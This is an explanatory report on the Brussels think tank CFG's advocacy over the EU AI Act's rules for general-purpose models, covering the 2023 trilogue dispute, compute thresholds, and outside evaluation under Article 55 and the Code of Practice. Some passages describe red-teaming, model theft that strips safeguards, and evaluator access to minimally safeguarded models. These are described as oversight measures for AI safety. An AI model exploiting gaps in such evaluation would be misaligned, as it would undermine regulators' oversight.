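# The Centre for Future Generations on the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose and foundation models

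## CFG and the 2023 dispute over foundation models

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) is a think tank in Brussels that advises European Union policymakers on new technologies, including artificial intelligence (AI). Its writing on the EU's AI Act mostly concerns the rules for companies that develop foundation models, the large, broadly trained AI models on which other companies build applications. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, gave its final approval on 21 May 2024. In the last weeks of 2023, a dispute over foundation models threatened to stop the Act from passing. CFG argued for binding rules, while France, Germany and Italy wanted to leave the developers to codes of conduct.

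### The organisation

Steven Schuurman, a Dutch software entrepreneur, and Laurens de Groot launched the organisation in March 2021 as the International Center for Future Generations (ICFG). According to ICFG's *Our Governance Plan 2021-2025* (2023), it hired its first staff and opened an office in Rotterdam a year later, and opened its Brussels headquarters in September 2023, two months before the dispute broke out. CFG's later account, *Introducing CFG, a brand built for a changing world*, puts the real start in late 2023, with "a handful of early staff members". The organisation was therefore still small and new when it took up the question of foundation models. It adopted its present name in late 2024, just after the new Commission won confirmation.

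Philanthropy pays for nearly all of CFG's work. The 2023 plan relied on €2 million a year for five years from the Dreamery Foundation and ruled out corporate donations and government grants. CFG's *Policy Plan 2026-2028* (2025) adds a second seed funder, the Tanka Foundation, and loosens the rule. CFG now declines "primary funding" from governments and corporations, which leaves room for smaller sums. It has since taken money from at least one public body, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, for work on the governance of solar geoengineering, which is unrelated to AI. The grant is listed in CFG's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), although CFG still describes itself on its website as "entirely philanthropically funded". During the 2023 dispute the older rule applied, and CFG took no money from the companies whose duties it was writing about. Its budget has grown considerably since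 then. In 2025 it spent €7.28 million against an income of €5.58 million and drew the difference from reserves.

CFG has also given up much of its AI work. *CFG's Advanced AI programme finds a new home* announced that the board was turning the advanced AI portfolio into an independent foundation called Arq, under Max Reddel, who had been with CFG since November 2022. The announcement is undated, but two other documents help date the move. On 4 November 2025, CFG's board approved a policy plan that still listed advanced AI among the programmes for 2026. By 2 June 2026, *Future-Proofing Europe*, from the local discussion group Brussels AGI Collective, was introducing one of the team's former researchers as "now at the Arq Foundation".

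It is less clear who now carries on the AI Act work. Arq took over the existing portfolio, but CFG said it would keep working on AI, and its July 2026 annual report still includes an advanced AI programme. Under that programme, CFG lists an Enforcement Tracker, which follows how authorities apply the EU's digital laws, including the AI Act. The report names no successor to Reddel.

### Models, applications and the 2021 draft

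GPT-4, from the American company OpenAI, is a foundation model. ChatGPT is an application, a product with a user interface built around such a model. OpenAI made both, but often different companies make the model and the application. For example, a firm may license a model from its developer, which the Act calls the provider, and use it to build a tool that ranks job applicants. That firm is then a downstream provider. The lawyer Innocenzo Genna (2024), in *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act*, compares the model to a wholesale component in telecoms, which customers never buy directly but which underlies what they do buy. Some people in the debate thought the law should cover only the finished product, while others wanted it to cover the whole chain of production.

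Kohn and van Neerven (2023) explain in *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?* that during the negotiations the Council used "foundation model" for the model itself and "general-purpose AI" for a system that may contain such a model along with ordinary software and an interface. The final law replaces "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model".

The Commission's 2021 draft had no category for foundation models. It sorted AI systems by their intended purpose. Software for ranking job applicants counted as high-risk because recruitment was on a list of sensitive uses, and its provider had to meet duties on data, documentation and human oversight. The provider of a spam filter had almost no duties. But a foundation model has no single intended purpose. The same model can draft a birthday card or screen job applicants, even if its developer had neither use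 in mind. The duties would then fall on the downstream provider, who may never have seen the training data and cannot retrain the model to fix a problem.

The member states tried three times to repair this before ChatGPT had become a household name, as Kohn and van Neerven recount. Slovenia, which held the Council's rotating presidency in late 2021, added an Article 52a that left general-purpose AI outside the Act until someone sold or used it for a purpose that the Act covered. The French presidency went further and attached certain obligations to any general-purpose AI that *might* serve as a high-risk system or as part of one. The Czech presidency then proposed that such AI should meet all the obligations of high-risk systems. All three kept the link to use, and that link was the difficulty. Either the developer escapes until somebody else chooses a use, or nearly every capable model is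 caught, since nearly every capable model might end up in a recruitment tool. (It is a little awkward for the later French position that a French presidency took the first step towards binding obligations, though a presidency drafts for the member states as a whole and not for its own government.)

### Article 28b and the Spanish tiers

In June 2023 the European Parliament cut the link. Its version of the Act had a new Article 28b, the first provision to use the term "foundation model", and it put obligations on these models regardless of their risk category. Before releasing a model, a provider would have to:

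- identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, and document the risks that remained;
- check the suitability and possible biases of its training data;
- test the model for performance, safety and cybersecurity, with independent experts as one suggested means;
- write technical documentation and instructions good enough for downstream providers to meet their own duties;
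- register the model in an EU database.

Developers of generative models would also have to publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data. Article 28b applied the same list of requirements to models of every size, from a start-up's model to GPT-4, including those released under open-source licences.

Parliament gave up that uniformity in the autumn. By then Parliament, the Council and the Commission were in trilogue, the closed negotiations that settle the text of an EU law. After the session of 24 October 2023, they seemed close to agreement on a tiered approach, with light duties for all foundation models and heavier ones for the most powerful. Spain, which now held the Council presidency and negotiated on the Council's behalf, put this approach into a draft on 5 November. All providers would document the performance and limits of their models and show that they complied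 with copyright law. Providers of the most powerful models would also register them in the EU's public database, assess their systemic risks and submit to audits. A provider that licensed its general-purpose system for high-risk purposes would have to name the likely high-risk uses and give downstream companies the information they needed to comply.

The draft did not specify which models were "the most powerful". The Council wanted the Commission to set the criteria by secondary legislation within 18 months of the Act's entry into force. Parliament wanted the criteria in the Act itself so that it could vote on them.

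A proposal on enforcement followed two days later, which the law firm Akin's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023) summarises. The Commission alone would investigate and enforce some of the obligations, on its own initiative or after a complaint. It could demand access to a model, order a provider to comply and impose sanctions. The proposal also required adversarial testing of "high-impact" models by red teams, which act as attackers to find weaknesses. These teams could be "internal or qualified external", so the most powerful models could have been tested with no outsider involved.

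### The joint paper of France, Germany and Italy

The talks broke down on 9 November at a meeting of the Council's working group on telecommunications, where several member states objected to any rules for foundation models. Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early because there was nothing left to discuss. On 15 November Brando Benifei, one of the two members steering the Act through Parliament, described a fallback in which the Act would not cover foundation models and a later body would deal with them. He told Agence Europe that this was "not the desired scenario" (*Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*).

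France, Germany and Italy circulated their alternative on Saturday 18 November, as a "non-paper", the EU's name for an informal position document. Reuters' *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation* (2023) gives its central phrase, "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", and its objection to "un-tested norms". The plan had these parts, in Agence Europe's account:

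- The Act would regulate general-purpose AI systems and their uses. It would contain no rules for the foundation models underneath.
- Developers would follow a code of conduct in line with the principles that the G7 countries had agreed in their Hiroshima AI Process.
- Under the code they would publish technical data sheets, usually called model cards, with information about the model, its intended uses and the results of bias studies.
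- A European body would take charge of AI governance and draw up guidelines.
- Nobody would face sanctions at first. They could follow only after repeated breaches of the code.

Press accounts differ on how mandatory the "mandatory self-regulation" was. The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation* describes rules that companies could choose to adopt and that would bind them once they had signed up. If that is right, a developer could avoid the code by not signing. Agence Europe mentions no such choice. It is also unclear how long the arrangement was meant to last. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reports that the three governments proposed it for an interim period, and Euractiv (2023) likewise refers to codes without an *initial* sanction regime. So the paper left room for something stricter later, though none of these accounts mentions a date or a trigger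 for it.

### Why the three governments wanted it

The governments argued from principle. They wrote that the Act "regulates the application of AI and not the technology as such", and that the risks lie in how people apply AI systems. In their view, rules for models would therefore break with the law's design. Their description fits the 2021 draft, but Parliament disputed whether that design still made sense for a product with no fixed application.

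Kohn and van Neerven also write that the three governments changed position under pressure from national AI companies, naming Mistral, a French start-up, and Aleph Alpha, a German competitor of OpenAI. Both companies feared that heavy rules would put them at a disadvantage against American and Chinese rivals. OpenAI, Meta and Google were already far ahead in computing power, money, data and talent, and the European companies worried that regulation would slow them just as they had begun to gain ground. Aleph Alpha had just announced a funding commitment of $500 million.

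The worry, though understandable, fits Article 28b much better than the proposal under discussion in November. Spain's tiered proposal put the heavy duties on developers of the most powerful models, most of whom were not European. Mistral and Aleph Alpha would have had to write documentation and respect copyright law, and would have faced the rest only if they caught up with the leading developers. Those later duties would still be a real burden for a company that plans to catch up, though nobody could yet say when they would apply, because the criteria for the upper tier were still in dispute.

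The governments also wanted one code for all providers. According to The Decoder, they were concerned that if a code bound only the large, mainly American providers, customers would trust smaller European providers' products less, even though the exemption might seem to favour them. The concern is reasonable, but it is in tension with the governments' complaint about burdens. If customers value suppliers that are subject to rules, then being subject to them has some benefit for Mistral too.

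### From deadlock to law

The Commission offered a compromise on 19 November, one day after the joint paper circulated. The compromise kept two tiers and adopted the paper's idea of model cards, which every provider of a general-purpose AI model would have to produce. Models with systemic risk, measured at first by the computing power used in training, would carry additional monitoring duties. The Commission would draw up non-binding codes of practice to help companies comply. The text did not mention sanctions.

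Negotiators took this as their new basis on 21 November but were deadlocked again within a week. Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock* describes the meeting of 27 November. Parliament's negotiators would now accept a code of conduct, but only in addition to basic legal duties for all models. For models with systemic risk, they wanted binding rules on cybersecurity, evaluation and testing. They were also considering whether a future AI Office should examine the documentation and evaluate the models itself. The Spanish presidency replied that it did not intend to go beyond codes of conduct. On the same day, Amnesty International urged the three governments to stop delaying the Act, while six technology and industry associations wrote to the negotiators in favour of "co-regulation". CFG's article against the joint paper dates from the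 same period.

The member states' ambassadors were due to discuss a revised mandate for the presidency on 1 December. The last trilogue opened on 6 December and ended on 8 December in a political deal that set two tiers of binding duties for general-purpose models.

Some governments disliked the outcome on foundation models and, as Genna recounts, discussed reopening the negotiations. The threat was serious because four member states can block a law in the Council if they represent enough of the EU's population. France, Germany and Italy together had enough people and needed only one more country. But the ambassadors approved the text on 2 February 2024, Parliament adopted it on 13 March, and the Council followed on 21 May.

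## CFG's case for binding rules instead of self-regulation

CFG set out its position in *Europe's imperative to shape a safe AI future*, a short article with no date or byline. CFG mentions OpenAI's dismissal and rehiring of its leaders and treats the Act as unfinished, so the article must have been written between late November 2023 and the 8 December deal on the Act.

CFG wanted the negotiators to keep foundation models in the Act. It argued that flaws in a model pass into every application built on it, and that self-regulation would leave the most powerful developers with the fewest rules. It said OpenAI's crisis showed how fragile these companies' own governance is. It also argued that tiered rules would help European firms and that the EU could set a standard for the rest of the world.

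### Flaws that pass downstream

CFG argues that regulating only applications is "like inspecting individual rooms while ignoring the building's overall design", because a foundation model's data and algorithms shape how each application behaves. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament who held a post at CFG, made the same point in a video commentary that November, saying that problems in a foundation model "ripple through like an earthquake" in many applications.

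Arthur Mensch of Mistral took the opposing view, saying "We cannot regulate an engine devoid of usage" (quoted in Willison, 2023). He argued that the law bans malware rather than regulating the programming language C, which people can use to write it, and that language models are just a more abstract tool of the same kind.

A program in C does what its author wrote, but an application built on a language model also inherits whatever the model learned in training, which the application's author usually can't inspect or undo. The comparison therefore fails on the point that matters to CFG's argument. The signatories of an open letter to the German government, which Marcus quotes in *Give me compromise, or give me chaos*, argued that only providers know a model's training data and likely vulnerabilities, and that risks left alone at that level "won't be mitigated at all". This goes too far,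 since a downstream firm can filter a model's output or choose another model. CFG's own claim, that rules for applications "cannot fully prevent potential harm", is easier to defend. Mensch still has a point, because a well-tested model can end up in a badly designed product. CFG's argument therefore supports rules for both models and applications.

CFG's article opens with misuse and loss of control but doesn't return to either, although they would have made a stronger argument. The Act's rules for listed sensitive uses, such as recruitment, don't cover someone who gets a chatbot's help with a cyberattack. Kersti Kaljulaid, a former president of Estonia, relied on such risks much more directly. In *Why Europe Must Not Let AI Firms Put Profits Before People*, Kaljulaid (2023) listed bioterrorism and attacks on critical infrastructure among the reasons to make developers check their models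 before release.

By the end of November, part of the industry had accepted some of CFG's reasoning. The German AI Association (2023), which represents more than 400 companies, agreed with the three governments that the Act should keep its focus on applications. But it warned that poorly documented models would leave downstream firms with "a liability risk that they cannot adequately manage", and it supported a defined list of minimum requirements for developers. DOT Europe and five other technology associations wanted the Act to set up a formal way for developers to share information about their models' capabilities and limits. The remaining dispute was over whether developers also had to test their models and reduce the risks, and who would check.

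### A CV-screening tool under each proposal

Suppose a firm of twenty people licenses a large model and builds a tool that ranks job applicants. Recruitment is a high-risk use, so the firm has legal duties under every version of the Act. Before launch, it tests the tool on pairs of CVs that differ only in the first name and finds that the tool ranks those with women's names lower for engineering jobs.

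The firm can strip out names, rewrite its instructions to the model, have a person review each rejection, or change supplier. But the bias stays in the model, which may infer gender from other details, such as membership of a women's football club. Only the developer can examine the training data and retrain the model, which also benefits every other customer. No law changes what each company can do, but the proposals differ in how much the developer must do before the firm discovers the problem. Kutterer (2024) explains in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* that the Commission's 2021 draft only required suppliers of pre-trained models to cooperate with the companies that used them.

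| Proposal | What the developer must do | What the firm gets |
|---|---|---|
| Commission draft, 2021 | Cooperate "as appropriate" | Whatever information it can obtain from the developer |
| Joint paper of France, Germany and Italy | Publish a model card that includes the results of bias studies | The card, with no sanctions at first if it is poor |
| Parliament's Article 28b | Check the training data for bias, test the model and reduce foreseeable risks | Instructions good enough for the firm to meet its own duties |
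| Spanish tiers | Document the model's performance and limits; for the most powerful models, also assess systemic risks and submit to audits | Documentation, plus information on high-risk uses if the licence covers them |

An honest model card would help the firm a good deal, since it might reveal the bias before the firm built anything, but a vague one could leave the firm unaware of it. Article 28b would have obliged the developer to look for bias, though no developer could anticipate every use.

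Under the Spanish tiers, the developer of a mid-sized model has few duties beyond documentation, even though bias passes downstream from such a model just as easily as from a larger one. CFG's argument about downstream flaws therefore supports duties for models of every size, but its economic argument depends on sparing the smaller ones. The two arguments are consistent if most applications rely on a few very large models, but CFG didn't argue this.

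### Whether the joint paper exempted foundation models

CFG wrote that the joint paper "exempts foundation models", with the paradoxical result that the companies building the riskiest AI would be "the least regulated". "Exempts" is accurate for the Act's binding rules but too strong for the proposal as a whole. The codes were to be mandatory, and the three governments wrote, in a passage quoted by Reuters, that a governance body "could check the application of model cards". They also left room for sanctions later. CFG's wording probably misled few readers, since the same paragraph says developers "would be allowed to self-regulate". The description in Future of Life Institute's *Protect the EU AI Act* of an exemption "from regulation entirely" is harder to justify.

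The sanctions were a distant prospect, though. Euractiv reported that they would require repeated breaches of the codes, a "proper" analysis and an impact assessment. Somebody would first have to detect the breaches, and a body that merely "could" check model cards might never check them. Bareis (2023), in *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act*, asked how a rule can be mandatory with no way to enforce it. The letter to the German government also warns that one unsafe model can endanger the public, so a code that most developers respect may still fail.

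CFG had the stronger argument on substance in this exchange, but it overstated its paradox. OpenAI sells applications as well as models, so it would have had to follow the rules for applications like anyone else. Most small companies would not have faced heavy duties, since the Commission had estimated, as Kutterer notes, that high-risk uses would make up no more than 5 to 15% of AI applications. The imbalance is real for the CV-screening firm but hardly exists for companies with lower-risk products, such as spam filters.

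### The crisis at OpenAI

OpenAI had just dismissed and then rehired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and CFG took this as a warning about governance at the leading AI companies. It argued that such power struggles can intensify the race towards more capable systems, because companies may put speed ahead of safety to keep their lead or respond to internal pressure.

This is the weakest of CFG's arguments. CFG gives no evidence that OpenAI cut any safety work because of the crisis, and one company's turmoil is a poor guide to the others. Article 28b would not have addressed the problem either, since its duties concerned models, not boards. The episode does support a narrower point, which CFG comes close to making. A voluntary commitment depends on the people who run the company, who can change as suddenly as they did at OpenAI, whereas a legal duty binds whoever is in charge.

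Stanford CRFM, a research centre on foundation models, included company governance in its own proposal for the Act. The proposal would require providers of high-impact models to publish their policies for managing risk, including who is accountable for it.

### Tiers, costs and small companies

CFG also made an economic case. It claimed that heavier duties for larger models would level the playing field for European developers, and that rules for developers would make compliance simpler for the small companies downstream. It cited the support of "over 45,000 digital SMEs" (small and medium-sized enterprises). Kaljulaid gives the same figure as the membership of the European DIGITAL SME Alliance. The Alliance did want rules for foundation models, but its position as one association does not amount to 45,000 separate endorsements.

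CFG also credited the tiers to the wrong text. It wrote that Article 28b "introduces a tiered regulatory approach, with larger models facing more scrutiny". Parliament's Article 28b had no tiers by size, as others recognized at the time. The German AI Association described Parliament's position as "horizontal obligations for all FM developers", and EleutherAI, GitHub and other supporters of open-source AI asked lawmakers to make the article's requirements proportional. The Spanish presidency proposed the tiers in the autumn, and CFG may have been using the article's number for a compromise then under discussion. The mistake still matters because Parliament's version would have put the same duties on Mistral as on OpenAI.

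Industry's complaints about cost began with that version. In June 2023 more than 150 executives, including the heads of Renault and Siemens, warned that it could drive companies and investors out of Europe, as Fortune (2023) reported. In November, the trade association DIGITALEUROPE's *Let's give AI in Europe a fighting chance* (2023) said that a company with 50 employees could pay well over €300,000 to put one AI-enabled product on the market. But this cost falls mainly on companies like the CV-screening firm. That is an argument against expensive rules for applications and, if anything, supports CFG's view that developers should do more of the work.

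Stanford CRFM tried to estimate what developers' own duties would cost. It proposed a transparency report for all commercial foundation models and judged 13 of its 16 items to have "minimal cost" and the other three "some cost". These informal estimates leave out the cost of lawyers. Stanford CRFM could not estimate the cost of the heavier duties for high-impact models, but expected it to be small compared with the cost of building such models.

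A harder problem for CFG is where to draw the line between tiers. DIGITALEUROPE wrote that the concept of a "high-impact" model "cannot be measured". The Spanish presidency had suggested drawing the line by training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a computer performs. European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), a joint statement with Aleph Alpha and two other companies, denied any correlation between FLOP and capability. It also predicted that a compute threshold would need constant updating and be easy to evade.

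The denial is hard to accept. The Future Society's *Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown* (2023) argued that compute roughly tracks how general a model's capabilities are, and that generality predicts risk "quite well". Developers also know in advance how much compute a model will use, because compute is a major part of their costs. But the critics were right that any fixed threshold would become outdated. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who favoured the tiers, conceded to Marcus that the criterion was imperfect and would need refining. CFG proposed no criterion, so its article leaves this objection unanswered.

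Aleph Alpha, one of the two companies that reportedly pressed for the joint paper, had supported compulsory outside testing for closed models less than a month earlier. Its statement proposed sorting models by openness instead of size. Developers who published their models and risk documentation would have only light duties, while closed models would undergo regular external red-teaming before release and independent audits afterwards.

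Other companies rejected that idea in *Europe needs proportionate regulation to be a leader in AI research*, a joint letter from European industry that called external testing regardless of risk impractical. The letter's sentence in favour of "collaborative approaches" closely resembles one in Google's paper on the tiers (2023). The resemblance suggests, but does not prove, that the drafters shared some material.

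The German AI Association made an argument that CFG could have used. A firm that cannot judge a model's risks will prefer a supplier that promises to cover the firm's legal liability, and only rich developers can make that promise. Kutterer writes that OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had already made it for copyright claims. Mistral and Aleph Alpha might therefore have lost customers if the duties were weak.

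### A global standard

CFG's last reason was that European rules could become a model for other countries. It saw "a growing global consensus" on tighter regulation of AI at its foundations. Governments had taken up the subject, but mostly without binding law. Supporters of the Spanish proposal acknowledged this in a letter that the Open Markets Institute co-signed and quotes in *Major researchers, think tanks, CSOs support Spanish foundation models risk management approach*. They counted the G7 code of conduct and the American executive order on AI among "non-regulatory efforts", although Bareis points out that the order did require developers to notify the government of their safety tests. France, Germany and Italy could have claimed the same consensus for their own plan, since they took its principles from the G7.

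The hope that other countries would copy the EU's rules rested mainly on precedent. The EU's data protection law had inspired similar laws elsewhere, and one commentator told Fortune that the first mover can "set the pace". In *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results* (2023), the legal scholar Philipp Hacker called the December deal "a strong signal" that the EU remained a major force in technology regulation. It was still uncertain whether other countries would follow. DIGITALEUROPE noted that barely 3% of the world's AI unicorns, start-ups worth at least a billion dollars, came from the EU. Europe would have to rely more on the size of its market, which foreign developers wanted to reach, than on its own AI industry.

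### CFG's allies and its influence

Many others made the same case. Euronews (2023) reported an open letter of 26 November to the French, Italian and German leaders, in which experts opposed self-regulation. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and AI critic, lists Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell, Schaake and himself as signatories of "a pair of open letters". One is the letter to the German government. The other contains a more precise version of CFG's economic argument, that binding rules would cover fewer than 20 well-funded developers worldwide and protect thousands of European companies that use their models.

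Schaake's signature links this campaign to CFG. She had joined CFG in December 2022 to lead its work on governing emerging technology, according to its announcement, *Marietje Schaake joins ICFG as practice lead for emerging technology governance* (2022). Her signature doesn't show that CFG signed as an organisation, and there is no record that it did. Kersti Kaljulaid's article in TIME, published on 28 November, overlaps strikingly with CFG's. Both mention the OpenAI crisis, the 45,000 small companies and the tiered approach. But these arguments were common that week, and no source ties Kaljulaid to CFG. *Affiliations*, a current list on her website, does not include it.

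CFG's allies had already worked out the details missing from its article. Two months earlier, The Future Society had published a blueprint with three tiers, which it estimated would cover about ten providers of cutting-edge models, about 14 of other general-purpose models and more than 400 of generative AI systems. Stanford CRFM wanted to sort models by their impact on society, measured for instance by the number of customers or dependent applications, and to let the future AI Office set and revise the threshold. It offered this as a compromise between the negotiators, not as its ideal law.

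The deal of 8 December gave CFG the binding rules it wanted, but no source shows that CFG helped bring them about. Parliament's negotiators had insisted on binding duties for months, and the EU commissioner Thierry Breton had publicly criticised Mistral's lobbying. The advocacy group ControlAI lists the defeat of the exemption among its achievements on its page *Campaign against exemptions for Foundation Models in the EU AI Act*, but does not show how its campaign changed any negotiator's position.

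## CFG's assessment of the final rules for general-purpose models

CFG reviewed the finished law in *The EU AI Act: Regulatory Exemplar or Cautionary Tale?*, an article first published in Tech Policy Press. CFG's own copy is undated, but its contents show that it was written between the Council's vote on 21 May 2024 and December 2024. CFG called the Act "a solid start" and praised the EU for regulating general-purpose models directly, despite heavy lobbying. But it saw "glaring loopholes" in the rules for the most powerful models, mainly because companies would check those models themselves. It also warned that the rules could be out of date before they applied.

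### Duties under Articles 53 and 55

Article 53 covers all providers of general-purpose models. According to guidance from the European Commission, they must:

- keep technical documentation ready for the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models;
- give downstream providers the information they need to understand the model's abilities and limits;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
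- publish a summary of the content they used for training.

Open-source providers can be exempt from the first two duties.

Under these rules, the firm with the CV-screening tool would learn where the training data came from and how the developer selected it. But Article 53 doesn't require the developer to remove a gender bias, whereas Parliament's Article 28b might have. The final law only partly addresses the problem CFG raised in 2023, that flaws pass downstream. CFG didn't mention this gap in 2024, when it had turned its attention to the most powerful models.

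Those models fall under Article 55 if they pose "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. Their providers must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and reduce any systemic risks from developing, selling or using them. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models and their physical infrastructure against theft and misuse. Open-source models are not exempt from these duties.

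Article 51 in the Commission's consolidated text places a model in this class if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission may also designate a model, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. Annex XIII, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, lists the criteria for designation, including the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data and the number of business users.

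Under Article 52, a provider has two weeks to notify the Commission once a model meets the threshold or the provider learns that it will. The provider can argue that the model doesn't belong in the class, but the model stays there unless the Commission agrees.

### The compute threshold

A common rule of thumb for training compute is 6 × parameters × training tokens. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the word fragments that the model learns from. For each token, the model needs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. Two models trained on the same 15 trillion tokens can fall on opposite sides of the line:

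- With 70 billion parameters, the total is 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold.
- With 405 billion parameters, it is about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, more than three times the threshold.

With that much data, a model crosses the threshold at about 111 billion parameters. In *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the Commission estimated that a training run at the threshold costs tens of millions of euros.

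CFG called this "the most ambitious compute threshold to date" and compared it with the 10^26 FLOP in the American executive order of October 2023. The lower number is the stricter one, because it catches models earlier. The 405-billion-parameter model would have escaped the American threshold, which on the same data starts at about 1.1 trillion parameters. The European rules also asked for more, since they oblige companies to reduce risks as well as report on them. (The order had a much lower threshold, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequences, so CFG's claim holds only for general-purpose models.)

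President Trump revoked the US order in January 2025, but California used the same 10^26 threshold in its frontier AI law that September. The EU's 10^25 threshold was still in the Act's consolidated text of 27 July 2026, but the Commission describes it as "currently under review" in *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*.

As hardware gets cheaper, more ordinary models cross the compute threshold, which is a reason for the review to raise it. The review also has a reason to lower it, because better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with less compute. DeepSeek's V3, for example, a Chinese model from December 2024, competed with leading American models with roughly 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute, a third of the amount that triggers the presumption. That estimate is based on the roughly 37 billion parameters it uses for each token and the 14.8 trillion tokens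 it was trained on. Training compute also doesn't capture what a model gains from "thinking" for longer when it answers.

CFG conceded that the compute threshold "may be imperfect" but thought it the best method available. That seems right for a first filter, since providers know their compute before they have a model to test. Mistakes can also be corrected, because a provider can contest the classification and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it notices the model in time.

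### CFG's three outside checks

CFG's main criticism was that the rules would "rely entirely on self-reported risk mitigation". Companies would red-team their own models, check their own cybersecurity and report the results to the AI Office. CFG wanted compulsory evaluations by third parties, both before development and before deployment, to examine:

- whether the company's information security is good enough to prevent theft of the model;
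- whether its plans for alignment, meaning for making the model behave as intended, are sufficient for the capabilities it expects;
- whether dangerous capabilities are emerging during training.

The timing matters because some harm is irreversible. A thief who copies a model before its release can remove its safeguards, and a later fine would not recover the copy.

One of CFG's reasons for outside evaluation doesn't work as stated. CFG wrote that companies "literally cannot evaluate such risks on their own" because there is no science of safe AI yet, but outsiders would lack that science too. The better reason is the conflict of interest. A company that has spent heavily on a model wants to find it safe, and an outsider with no stake in the release can report problems more freely.

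The criticism was a mostly accurate reading of Article 55. The article requires evaluation but not an outside evaluator, and the recitals mention independent external testing only as one option alongside internal testing.

### The Commission's own power to evaluate

CFG acknowledged one outside check, the AI Office's power to demand access to a model, but described it as a remedy for companies that fail "to properly self-regulate". Article 92 is wider than that. It lets the AI Office evaluate a model to assess compliance when the provider's information is insufficient, and also to investigate systemic risks at EU level, which doesn't depend on any failure by the company. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluations.

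*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) set out the details two years after CFG's article. The Commission may ask for access to the model's weights (its trained parameters), source code and the infrastructure that runs it, up to every level of access that the company's employees have. It can make the company switch off logging so that the company can't watch the evaluation. When it assesses an expert's independence, it must consider any contracts with providers over at least the previous 12 months. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there appears to be an infringement and a risk of serious damage.

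The Commission can now act before a model is released, which weakens CFG's claim that the Act lacks third-party oversight at that stage. But CFG wanted a check that every next-generation model would have to pass. Article 92 allows such a check without requiring it, so most models will probably be released without one. How far the AI Office can use this power depends on its staff and priorities.

### External evaluators in the Code of Practice

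The Code of Practice of July 2025 comes closer to what CFG wanted. Providers can use this voluntary document to show that they meet their duties under the Act. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) drafted its safety and security chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Schaake, who had joined CFG in 2022, chaired one of the working groups, but this doesn't show that CFG shaped the text.

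Companies that sign the Code must have qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risk, on top of their own tests, as part of a full assessment before release. The evaluators should get enough time and adequate access. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate in most cases, and access may include the model's internal activations and a version with the fewest safeguards. The company may not store or analyse the evaluators' inputs or the model's outputs without the evaluators' permission. After release, the company must also give outside evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and may not retaliate against them for publishing their findings.

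There are two exceptions. The first is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one that already counts as safe. A talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, *The EU Code of Practice*, gives the example of a company that trains three models of different sizes together, demonstrates the safety of the largest and applies similar safeguards to the others. The evidence behind the comparison can be weak, since a model released before the Code can serve as the reference even if no outsider tested it. But a newer model doesn't qualify if it scores noticeably higher on relevant benchmarks, so the exception shouldn't cover the big jumps in capability that worried CFG.

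The second exception matters more for those models. A company may go ahead without outside evaluators if it searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. It then decides for itself whether the risks are acceptable, but must allow for the extra uncertainty. The first draft of the Code was simpler. The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large-scale models* quotes a commitment to "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", for example by the AI Office and suitable third parties.

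Against CFG's list, the Code does much less for checks before and during development:

| What CFG wanted outsiders to check | What the Code requires | Role of outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Information security | Security measures suited to the attackers the company expects | Regular reviews, but only if the company's own expertise is inadequate |
| Alignment plans before development | A safety framework, and a report before release that includes plans for future models | None before training; the AI Office receives the documents |
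| Dangerous capabilities during training | Lighter tests at set points, such as amounts of compute | None required |
| Dangerous capabilities before release (part of CFG's wider demand) | Full evaluation | Required, with the two exceptions |

The Code also binds only those who sign it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that signatories enjoy a "presumption of conformity", which would be a strong incentive to sign. However, the Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Meta refused to sign in July 2025. Companies that do not sign must show the Commission in some other way that they meet the Act's duties, and that could involve no external evaluator.

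Even among signatories, results may be hard to compare. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that providers have considerable discretion over how they evaluate and report biological risks, and that their methods and baselines differ. This supports CFG's distrust of self-reporting, though outside evaluators' results would also be hard to compare if their methods differed.

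The AI Office is still working out what good external evaluation looks like. In October 2026 the Commission published *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, a report on a workshop about scoring evaluators for qualifications and independence. Independence matters because under the Code a company appoints its own evaluators. On 27 November, in *Call for participants*, the Commission asked for proposals on "embedded" evaluation, in which outsiders work for an extended period with access like that of employees. They might see training data, incident records and models that the company uses only internally. This is the closest the EU has come to CFG's idea of oversight during development, but so far it is only the subject of a workshop planned for January 2027, and companies have no duty to allow it.

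### Cost, scarcity and secrecy

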